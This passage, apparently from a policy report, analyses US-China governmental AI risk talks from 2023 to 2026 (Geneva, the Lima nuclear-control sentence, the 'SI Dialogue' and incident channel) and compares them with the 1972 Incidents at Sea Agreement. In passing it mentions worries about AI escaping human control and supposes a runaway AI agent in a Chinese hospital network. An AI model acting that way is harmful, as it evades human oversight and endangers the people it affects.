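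The scale is harder to judge because the 2026 fact sheet, unlike the earlier ones, gives no staff numbers and leaves much of the work it lists undated. Congress kept CDC's global health budget at $693 million for fiscal 2026, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 Labor, Health and Human Services*, but that figure covers the whole world.

American withdrawal from the WHO, which took effect on 22 January 2026, weakens the arrangement that has worked best in emergencies. China reported H7N9 to the WHO in 2013, and American scientists entered China on WHO missions in 1998, 2003 and 2020. The requirement to send influenza samples promptly was also a WHO rule, and Washington will find it harder to invoke from outside. The two agencies can still exchange information directly. But if a new virus appeared in Guangdong and Beijing turned down an American offer of help, as it did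 in January 2020, CDC could no longer count on a place in the WHO's team.

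## A mandate from the top: AI talks in 2023 and 2024

American and Chinese officials dealing with AI had no history of working together, whereas influenza scientists from the two countries had collaborated for about 25 years before George W. Bush and Hu Jintao discussed a joint programme on new diseases. The officials' first bilateral talks on AI risks came from a one-sentence agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside in November 2023, at the summit that also restored military talks. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the two leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the agreement without mentioning risk or safety.

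The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a "modest deliverable" and noted that the talks' form and substance were unclear. The presidents had not publicly named a lead agency, set a date or said how often officials should meet.

The Americans went to Xi first because he had gathered so much power that lower-level diplomacy often achieved little, a senior White House official told reporters before the summit (Radio Free Asia, *Xi and Biden reinstate direct military talks*). Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, believes Xi and Wang Yi were convinced in principle that the two countries should talk about AI. But he said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that they felt much less urgency than Washington did and expected a long process. Officials took six months to hold a first meeting.

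### Geneva, May 2024

The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials expected each side to explain how it defined "risk" and "safety", but did not expect a joint statement, according to Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024). The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and the Chinese readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, list who took part.

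| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, foreign ministry |
| Leaders' usual work | Technology and national security; emerging technology | Relations with North America and Oceania |
| Also present | Commerce Department | Ministries of science and of industry; economic planning commission; internet regulator; Communist Party's foreign affairs office |

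Neither government listed its armed forces among the participants. The Commerce Department then housed the new US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, but the American statement names only departments, so it does not show whether any institute staff attended.

Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. Washington said it had raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". An Associated Press report in Newsday noted that Washington did not specify the misuse. Geopolitechs guessed that it meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. Beijing said it had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure", which would include the export controls on advanced chips. It also argued that the United Nations should lead on global AI rules, a point missing from the American statement. According to the Chinese readout,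 both sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks, and promised to carry out what the presidents had agreed.

### Two delegations with different purposes

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* reports a similar account from four attendees, who said the Chinese dismissed American worries about AI escaping human control as academic and soon turned to export controls. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese also proposed joint research projects, which Washington was unlikely to accept for the same reason it restricts chip exports.

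Beijing's choice of Yang supports this account. The Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department normally negotiates on global AI governance. Because it did not lead the Chinese side this time, Geopolitechs inferred that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to manage relations with Washington. As director-general for North America, Yang is responsible for the whole relationship, including chips and Taiwan, so he has little reason to keep AI safety separate from those issues. He also probably has little to contribute on how to test a model.

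But the Chinese delegation also included officials from the internet regulator, which already supervised China's chatbots, and from the science and industry ministries, which knew the companies that built them. The American team may also have been less technical than Singer suggests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes both delegations as generalists from diplomatic and security offices who lacked the skill to evaluate advanced models and had no authority over them. Both accounts can be true if the Americans knew more about the risks than their Chinese counterparts but did not test the models themselves.

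Sullivan says Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". A government has some reason to suspect a proposal for restraint when it is behind in a technology and its rival is denying it the equipment to catch up. Chinese experts also told Geopolitechs that their country was ahead on regulation. Chinese companies had to label AI-generated content and submit to safety evaluations, while American companies mostly made voluntary promises, so an American lecture on safety might sound odd to them. But the Chinese rules mostly dealt with ordinary harms such as false content and did not address the American concern about losing control of advanced systems.

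Singer reports that Washington refused to trade chips for safety commitments, and he thinks it was right to refuse. Beijing attended the talks while export controls were in force, so it had not made lifting them a precondition. But because no deal on chips was available and China was not interested in extreme risks, the two delegations had little left to negotiate.

In the same week, American and Chinese specialists with close government ties met in Thailand for what DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) called a deeper exchange. Because they held no official positions, they could discuss a scenario without committing anyone to it, but they also could not promise that either government would act on their conclusions.

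### The UN resolutions

The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, with China among the co-sponsors. In July, again without a vote, it adopted a Chinese-led resolution, which the United States co-sponsored, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

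Neither government gave up much by supporting the two resolutions, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding and both dealt only with civilian AI. Each also won the other's support for its preferred theme, safety for Washington and development for Beijing. The exchange was fair and stayed within a single subject. The July resolution shows that the quarrel in Geneva had not stopped diplomats in New York from working together.

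### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The U.S. Institute of Peace noted that China had never said this before.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses almost identical wording, so officials had evidently agreed on it beforehand. The White House also said the leaders had affirmed the need to address AI risks and to develop military AI prudently. Beijing's first readout left out both points, but the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which its spokesperson published a few hours later, included them. The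 omission therefore probably reflected emphasis rather than disagreement.

Later accounts often make the promise sound broader than it was. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes one to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. The sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Neither government's version of it contains the words "artificial intelligence", and it is clear that the sentence is about AI only because the surrounding passage is.

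A decision to use nuclear weapons depends on earlier steps that AI could carry out. Suppose a satellite detects heat from what may be missile launches. Software could assess whether they are missiles and where they are going (early warning), and other software could rank the possible responses (decision support) before a leader decides. If the software misidentifies a harmless event as an attack and recommends firing within five minutes, a leader who accepts the recommendation would still satisfy the Lima sentence on human control. This gap matters more if China is moving to launch on warning, because its leaders would have only minutes to question the software's output.

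Washington's own standard is stricter than the promise Xi accepted in Lima, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. In May 2024, an American official publicly urged China to match the US commitment, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore institute.

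The statement made only a general promise of prudence about conventional weapons, although an autonomous drone that sank a warship could start a war in which a leader would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It provides no means of verification. Neither country would let the other inspect the software in its command system, and engineers could change that software the day after an inspection. The presidents also left "human control" undefined, so it could mean anything from weighing the evidence to pressing a button.

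Some of these gaps would be hard to close. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would rather develop the Lima sentence into detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, and extend it to Britain, France and Russia.

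### An agreement reached while nuclear talks were halted

Beijing had halted nuclear arms control consultations four months before Lima. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate. If so, negotiations on it had begun by the time of the Woodside summit and continued through the halt. Some of them may have taken place in Sullivan's meetings with Wang Yi. AI safety was on the agenda when the two met near Beijing in August 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024).

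Xi could accept the sentence without resuming the consultations because it fell under the AI mandate from Woodside. It also did not require the Chinese armed forces to expose themselves, for example by sharing data on warheads or allowing a visit to a base. Sullivan therefore presented it as nuclear risk reduction, not arms control, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

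People disagree about how much Beijing conceded by agreeing to the sentence. Sullivan admitted in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, so Xi was giving up something he probably did not want. But Sullivan later argued that the agreement was harder to get than it looked, because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and China would be separating itself from Moscow. A reporter in Lima pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a declaration in Seoul opposing the use of AI in nuclear launches, and Sullivan would not say what had changed. He has an interest in presenting the result as hard-won, but the refusal in Seoul is some evidence that Beijing saw such language as a concession. Beijing may also simply have preferred making the promise to an American president to joining a declaration others had drafted.

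### Why there was no second round

After Geneva, both governments said they wanted to keep talking. Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, said so in June 2024, China-US Focus reported. In August, Sullivan and Wang agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The American readout mentioned only "next steps" on AI safety. The two men also arranged September's video call between military commanders but set no date for the AI talks.

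The presidents did not set one in Lima either. The White House readout listed four kinds of military contact that both leaders wanted to continue, but no further AI meeting. Sixteen days later, Washington restricted exports of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, the opposite of what the Chinese delegation had sought in Geneva. Beijing had suspended nuclear talks over Taiwan, but there is no public evidence that it cancelled or suspended the AI dialogue in response to the export restrictions. Chinese leaders were in no hurry and the Biden administration was due to leave office on 20 January 2025, so the two sides seem to have let the remaining weeks pass without meeting on AI again.

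After that, the talks remained stalled mainly because Washington lacked interest. Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to take up the dialogue and found it "far more laissez-faire" about AI. Sullivan served under Biden, a Democrat, but the new administration's conduct supports his account. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* also describes his government as lukewarm about the talks and more concerned with chips. According to Asia Society, the State Department's special envoy post, which Center had held, did not continue after the transition. The two governments agreed to restart the talks only when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

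### Did the leaders' mandate work?

Supporters of starting with leaders can point out that the officials' meeting in Geneva produced nothing concrete, while the presidents' meeting in Lima produced what Asia Society, writing in 2026, called the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries. The Geneva meeting would probably not have happened without Woodside. But people other than the presidents had negotiated the Lima sentence for over a year, and the summit gave them a deadline. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the sentence, but this is doubtful because neither government's account of Geneva mentions nuclear weapons.

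Asia Society is less favourable, arguing that an endorsement by leaders without institutions behind it creates "a channel rather than a process". Nobody in either government was permanently responsible for preparing the next AI meeting, so the dialogue lapsed when the people who had arranged the first one left. If regular meetings had been scheduled, Trump's officials would at least have had to decide whether to cancel one, but without a schedule they could end the dialogue by doing nothing.

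Regular meetings might not have saved the AI dialogue, however. The climate working group met regularly and still lapsed after Trump first took office. The defence policy talks continued into his second term, but Hegseth wanted military channels with China, whereas nobody of similar rank in Washington seems to have wanted an AI dialogue in 2025. An American counterpart for Yang would have helped only if someone more senior in Washington had wanted the talks to continue.

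## AI talks inside a wider bargain: 2026

By May 2026 AI talks with China had a senior supporter in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He had spent a year bargaining with Vice Premier He Lifeng over tariffs and rare earths, and he added AI to their agenda. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then discussed AI at each of their three meetings between May and November. This gave the talks an authority they had lacked in 2024, but it also put AI risk on the same agenda as aircraft orders and soybeans.

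### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and confirmed that their governments would hold a dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Bessent named the coming talks on "AI protocols", trade and investment as the visit's three most important achievements, AI Safety in China reported. He said the AI talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The two governments can easily share that aim, because neither has to limit its own AI programme to keep a model away from terrorists. Before the visit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover much more. Beijing did not define the dialogue's scope in its announcement.

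Much of the rest of the package was commercial. The White House's list of results included a first order of 200 Boeing aircraft and Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion of farm goods a year until 2028 (summarised in Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump's China visit highlights Iran deal*). China also agreed to address American concerns about rare-earth shortages, and the two governments set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged that Beijing mainly wanted to buy time by extending the trade truce and forestalling new American tariffs and export controls (*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026). Both governments therefore had reasons unrelated to AI to keep the meetings friendly.

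Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks, a timetable Beijing had not confirmed. They began after about eighteen weeks. In the meantime, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that Washington would tighten its controls anyway. There is no public evidence that either government deliberately delayed the talks, and Bessent may simply have been too optimistic.

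The first exchange took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, when Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met He for economic talks. The state news agency's report, carried in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI in one sentence at the end. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* reported that the same round also covered tariff cuts, the two new boards and the extension of the truce.

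The SI Dialogue thus held its first session before the presidents announced it. They agreed on the idea in May, their envoys worked on it in September, and the presidents published the result at the end of Xi's state visit that week. Some press reports described the session planned for November as the first, but the White House wrote of the "next" exchange, which fits the Chinese account better.

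### Two texts and two names

The White House published its list of results late on Friday 25 September, and Beijing published its own the next day. Their passages on AI are so similar that officials must have agreed on a common draft. The American wording below comes from the fact sheet as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the same Chinese passage from the State Council, China's cabinet.

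| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
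| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The White House also wrote that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and he posted that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The Chinese list does not include this agreement. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and continued to use its own term.

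The difference in wording looks harmless for now. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, but Trump uses it to mean all AI. If American officials took the term in the researchers' sense, they could say that an accident with an ordinary model fell outside the channel. The drafters of a formal agreement would have to settle which systems it covers. Until then, each government can use its preferred word, much as each published its own account of the 2015 cyber pledge.

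An October meeting would have fit the American wording on dates but not the Chinese wording. China's commerce ministry later gave a third version, "before the end of November" (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

More important, neither text names the participants, says how often they will meet, or mentions testing models or any limit on AI. The two governments had agreed only to build a channel, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. The idea behind the channel is still sound enough. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned before the May summit that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, and a quick message might prevent that.

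Trump had not promised much more. Before the summit he said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. Xi said at the White House that AI must stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

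### Why trade negotiators handle AI

On 28 September the Chinese commerce ministry said that Bessent and He, as leaders of the economic and trade talks, would set up the AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. It counted the understanding on AI among that round's results. The same day, the foreign ministry called what seems to be the same dialogue "intergovernmental" and an "important pathway" for global AI governance, in which it wants the United Nations to have the central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The two descriptions are compatible, but it is not clear what part the foreign ministry, which led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024, now has.

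There is a good case for this arrangement. Bessent and He can each take a question straight to their president, and Bessent sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. A Chinese vice premier also outranks the ministers of science and industry. Yang Tao, who led for China in Geneva, was a department head and could not give orders to other ministries. If the two envoys agreed that each country must have an office to receive warnings about AI, they could probably get those offices set up.

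They also meet about every two months. The New York round was their eighth since they first met in Geneva in May 2025. AI could go on the agenda each time, which would give the AI talks the regular schedule that the 2024 dialogue lacked.

Another argument is that the trade talks give each side something to lose, so Beijing would hesitate to walk out while negotiating lower tariffs. This protects the AI talks less than it seems to, because Beijing could keep discussing tariffs and decline to discuss AI. A government that drops one agenda item from a private meeting attracts less notice than one that cancels a separate AI session, so it also does itself less harm.

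The main objection is that AI becomes something to trade. In Geneva the Chinese delegation complained about export controls to Americans who had no authority to bargain over them. Bessent's department, by contrast, helped draft the November chip restrictions, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. He Lifeng can therefore ask Bessent for looser chip rules in return for a working incident channel, and Bessent can take the offer to Trump. No one has reported such an offer. As with any linkage, whether Washington should accept one depends on whether Beijing wants AI safety talks for their own sake.

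Bessent also has good reason to settle urgent commercial questions first, so AI may get only the time left over, even if neither government intends that.

Technical agencies have little visible role in these talks. The Chinese accounts of the September round name trade negotiators but no one who tests or regulates AI. Specialists may have attended without being named, and an exchange of views hardly requires them. But Bessent and He would need specialists to compare methods of testing AI models. Some of the Americans who could do this have worked for the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip rules. Bessent would therefore need help from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, with whom he has publicly disagreed over those rules.

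A trade negotiation also leaves out the armed forces. In China's list of September's results, AI is the seventh of eight items, and the promise to finish a memorandum on military crisis communications comes separately, after the list. The two militaries' working group on that memorandum has no reported connection to the AI dialogue. This separation may help keep an argument about chips out of the military channel, but it became a drawback when the presidents turned to military AI.

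### Bessent's speech and the chip rule

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. In the same speech, he discussed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, farm purchases and the Board of Investment.

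An exchange on testing would go well beyond the September texts. Chinese experts might welcome it if it were mutual. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had listed methods for evaluating models among the subjects fit for mutual exchange, but added that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington had written alone. American testers would worry about sharing a good test for dangerous abilities, because the other side would also learn from it which abilities to look for. Bessent did not say who would take part or when they would start.

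On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions also covered remote access, through which Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips can rent time on them in data centres abroad. Press reports do not say when the rule took effect, so it may not have been in force when the presidents met. On 20 November, however, Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed".

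China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. One option was to reinstate China's ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and other electronics. China had suspended the ban under the truce, and the suspension was due to expire later in November.

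### What the presidents agreed about military AI

Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour before an unplanned lunch. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the military use of AI, and he called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

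These are different promises. Suppose an officer orders a swarm of drones to launch and the drones then choose their own targets. The last version permits this because a human was involved in launching the operation, but the first does not, because choosing a target is surely a military decision. The word "major" would also need a definition, since a single strike on a patrol boat may look minor to the side that carries it out. "Involved" is no clearer than "human control", which the Lima sentence of 2024 left undefined.

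Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not report him mentioning the armed forces, autonomous weapons or an agreement on either. It does report a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, so Beijing was willing to publish agreements it thought it had reached.

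VOA reported in late November that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The joint declaration the two presidents issued with Vladimir Putin the same day dealt with nuclear risk, not AI.

Xi may have agreed in the meeting but preferred a broader phrase in public. That would suit the Chinese army, which has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council. Or Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi, to which Trump assented, as an agreement. There is some reason to suspect this, because Xi had used almost the same words about human control at the White House in September, when nobody claimed a military agreement. Bessent also had an incentive to report a success. But no Chinese official is reported to have contradicted him, and the two accounts do not conflict. The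 American government had not published an account when the first reports of the meeting appeared.

The 2026 understanding is wider than the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is much weaker. It rests on an American minister's recollection, given in several versions, whereas in 2024 both governments published nearly identical words that an official in either country can quote to the other. A Chinese colonel who receives a complaint about an autonomous drone could truthfully answer that his government has published no such rule.

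The presidents were the right people to make such a promise, since each commands his country's armed forces. Someone now has to put it in writing, but the AI dialogue is run by two economic officials who have no say over weapons, and the defence ministries' working groups have no known instruction to deal with AI. Liao thinks clear rules are needed on which decisions humans must make, because commanders under pressure will otherwise come to rely on AI recommendations. He also says there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Officers from both sides could begin by working through such scenarios together.

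### Did other disputes stop the AI talks?

Each AI meeting of 2026 had a dispute beside it:

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI | Dispute at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Presidents, Beijing | Agreement to hold a dialogue | Arms for Taiwan, which Trump called a negotiating chip |
| 20–23 September | Bessent and He, New York and Washington | First exchange of views | Tariffs and the expiring trade truce |
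| 23–25 September | Presidents, Washington | SI Dialogue and incident channel announced | Beijing's reported warning over the Taiwan arms package |
| 19 November | Presidents, Shenzhen | Spoken understanding on military AI, according to Bessent | The chip rule of 16 November |

There is no public evidence that either government withheld AI talks at any point in 2026. If Beijing had been using the talks as leverage, it would most likely have shown this in the days after 16 November. Washington had just restricted the computing power that Chinese AI companies depend on, and no dispute is closer to the subject of the talks. But the commerce ministry is not reported to have mentioned the dialogue when it threatened countermeasures, and Xi called for more coordination on AI and said that the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve at once.

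The AI talks have therefore fared better than the nuclear consultations, which Beijing halted over arms sales to Taiwan. One reason may be that Beijing wanted to keep Trump friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called him "Xi's best option", because Chinese officials blamed the new curbs on divisions within his administration and hoped that he would restrain them. On this view, Beijing spared the whole relationship rather than insulating the AI talks from other disputes, so the talks would have no other protection if Beijing gave up on Trump.

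Another reason is that the talks had so far required little of either government. They had exchanged views once, agreed to build a channel and restated that humans should be in control. Beijing had nothing to gain by refusing and would have looked irresponsible. A harder request, such as showing the Americans how a Chinese laboratory tests its models, would better show whether a dispute over chips can stop the talks.

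A dispute over another issue can still stop the AI talks, even if no official in either capital meant to link the two. In September, Beijing reportedly threatened to cancel the summit at which the presidents were due to announce the AI dialogue, among other things. The reported threat was not aimed at the dialogue itself, but if Trump had approved the Taiwan package that week, the AI announcement would probably have been lost with the rest.

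### Did Washington hold back to protect the summits?

Before the May summit, Amanda Hsiao wrote in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's collection that Trump had "held back new export controls" and delayed shows of support for Taiwan that would annoy Xi. Brookings also found that he had weakened policies meant to slow China's technological progress, and had let American companies sell China more advanced chips in return for giving the US government a share of the revenue. The $14 billion arms package for Taiwan was still unsigned in November, after all three summits.

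This is fair evidence of self-restraint, but motives are hard to separate. Trump may also have wanted the money that the chip sales brought in, and he may have been holding the arms package to win concessions rather than to protect a meeting. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* urged him to base arms sales on Taiwan's needs and American law instead of using them as leverage.

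None of these sources says that Washington delayed anything specifically for the sake of AI talks. Trump was protecting the truce and the summits, and AI was a small part of both.

By November the restraint had also weakened. Commerce announced the chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, although it could have waited a week with little harm. Allegations of Chinese spying connected with the chip maker Nvidia, which Beijing called groundless, had made leniency harder to defend in the United States. Trump was reassuring in person, though, and distinguished the most sophisticated chips from the less advanced ones that American companies may still sell. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the best that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

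Congress could pass measures that disrupt Trump's summits. A bipartisan group introduced a bill in April to tighten controls on chip-making equipment, and by November lawmakers were close to a deal to ban Chinese cars. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected the Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, to press for strict controls on advanced chips. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, Bessent and He will either stop meeting or meet only to repair it, leaving no channel for the AI dialogue.

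### The missing November session

Both governments had promised another exchange for November. A separate session of the SI Dialogue remains unconfirmed, because the accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not describe one or name anyone who attended. The presidents' meeting may have served as the exchange. The Korea Times had interpreted the September text that way, and Bessent said in his speech that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Bessent and He may also have discussed AI privately while both were in the city, or the session may have been postponed.

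Trade talks appear to have moved faster than the AI dialogue. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced it on the day of the summit, along with plans for an agricultural working group (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The ministry was also responsible for the AI dialogue and had promised a session that month, but the summit coverage mentions no announcement of one. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy. If negotiators take up the easiest subjects first, AI will usually come last.

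The state of the incident channel is just as uncertain. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and there has been no confirmed report since of an office, a telephone number or a test message. An American official who learned in early December of a runaway AI agent in a Chinese hospital's network would probably have had to reach Beijing through the embassy, the defence link or Bessent's own contacts.

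Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. In September, both confirmed that they would meet there, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. AI has not been confirmed as an agenda item. The action plan they ordered in Shenzhen would be the obvious place to put the military understanding in writing and set a date for the next session of the dialogue, but its published summary does not say the plan will cover AI.

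## Keeping risk talks apart from other disputes

Even with a firm date and a written text, either government could cancel the AI dialogue over Taiwan or chips. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem around 1970, when they wanted to stop their warships from colliding but went on competing everywhere else. They responded with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which is probably the best historical test of whether good design can protect technical talks from political disputes.

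### How two navies kept talking

In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped into each other and their aircraft flew dangerously close. Washington proposed talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate an agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to their practical approach and to keeping the talks away from political attention. But Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement at a summit, during Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow.

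The rules cover conduct that an officer on a ship's bridge can recognise, and they did not require either navy to give up ships or weapons. Ships must not simulate attacks on the other side's vessels or shine lights at their bridges. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger shipping or aircraft. The naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents, and delegations meet once a year to review how the agreement is working.

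The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) credits part of the agreement's success to its management by naval officers rather than career diplomats. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that before the first review, held in Washington in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told his delegation to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. The review produced a protocol that extended the agreement to merchant ships.

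The reviews survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but only after an argument in the Pentagon, which Winkler (2022) describes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. In April 1980 the US Navy complained of eight incidents involving the USS Harlan County, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow might then claim that Washington had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to raise violations. The delegation went but turned down the usual lavish outings, and its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

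The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage of a Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter had shot down. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the American commander in the Pacific said the harassment then stopped. Edward Melanson, a captain in the US delegation, thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. If he was right, the Soviet Navy had its own reasons to defend the agreement within the Soviet government and to want the meetings to continue.

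The system failed in 1985, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cut the social events from that year's review and the Soviets withdrew. He was protesting the death of Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer whom a Soviet sentry had shot in East Germany that March. *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*, a United Press International report in the Los Angeles Times, said the navies had held every earlier review on schedule. An editorial in the same newspaper, *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, said he had acted over the Navy's protests and without consulting the Secretary of State. The Soviets had accepted a similar snub in 1980, but may have reacted differently in 1985 because the Pentagon publicly tied the snub to one killing and demanded an apology.

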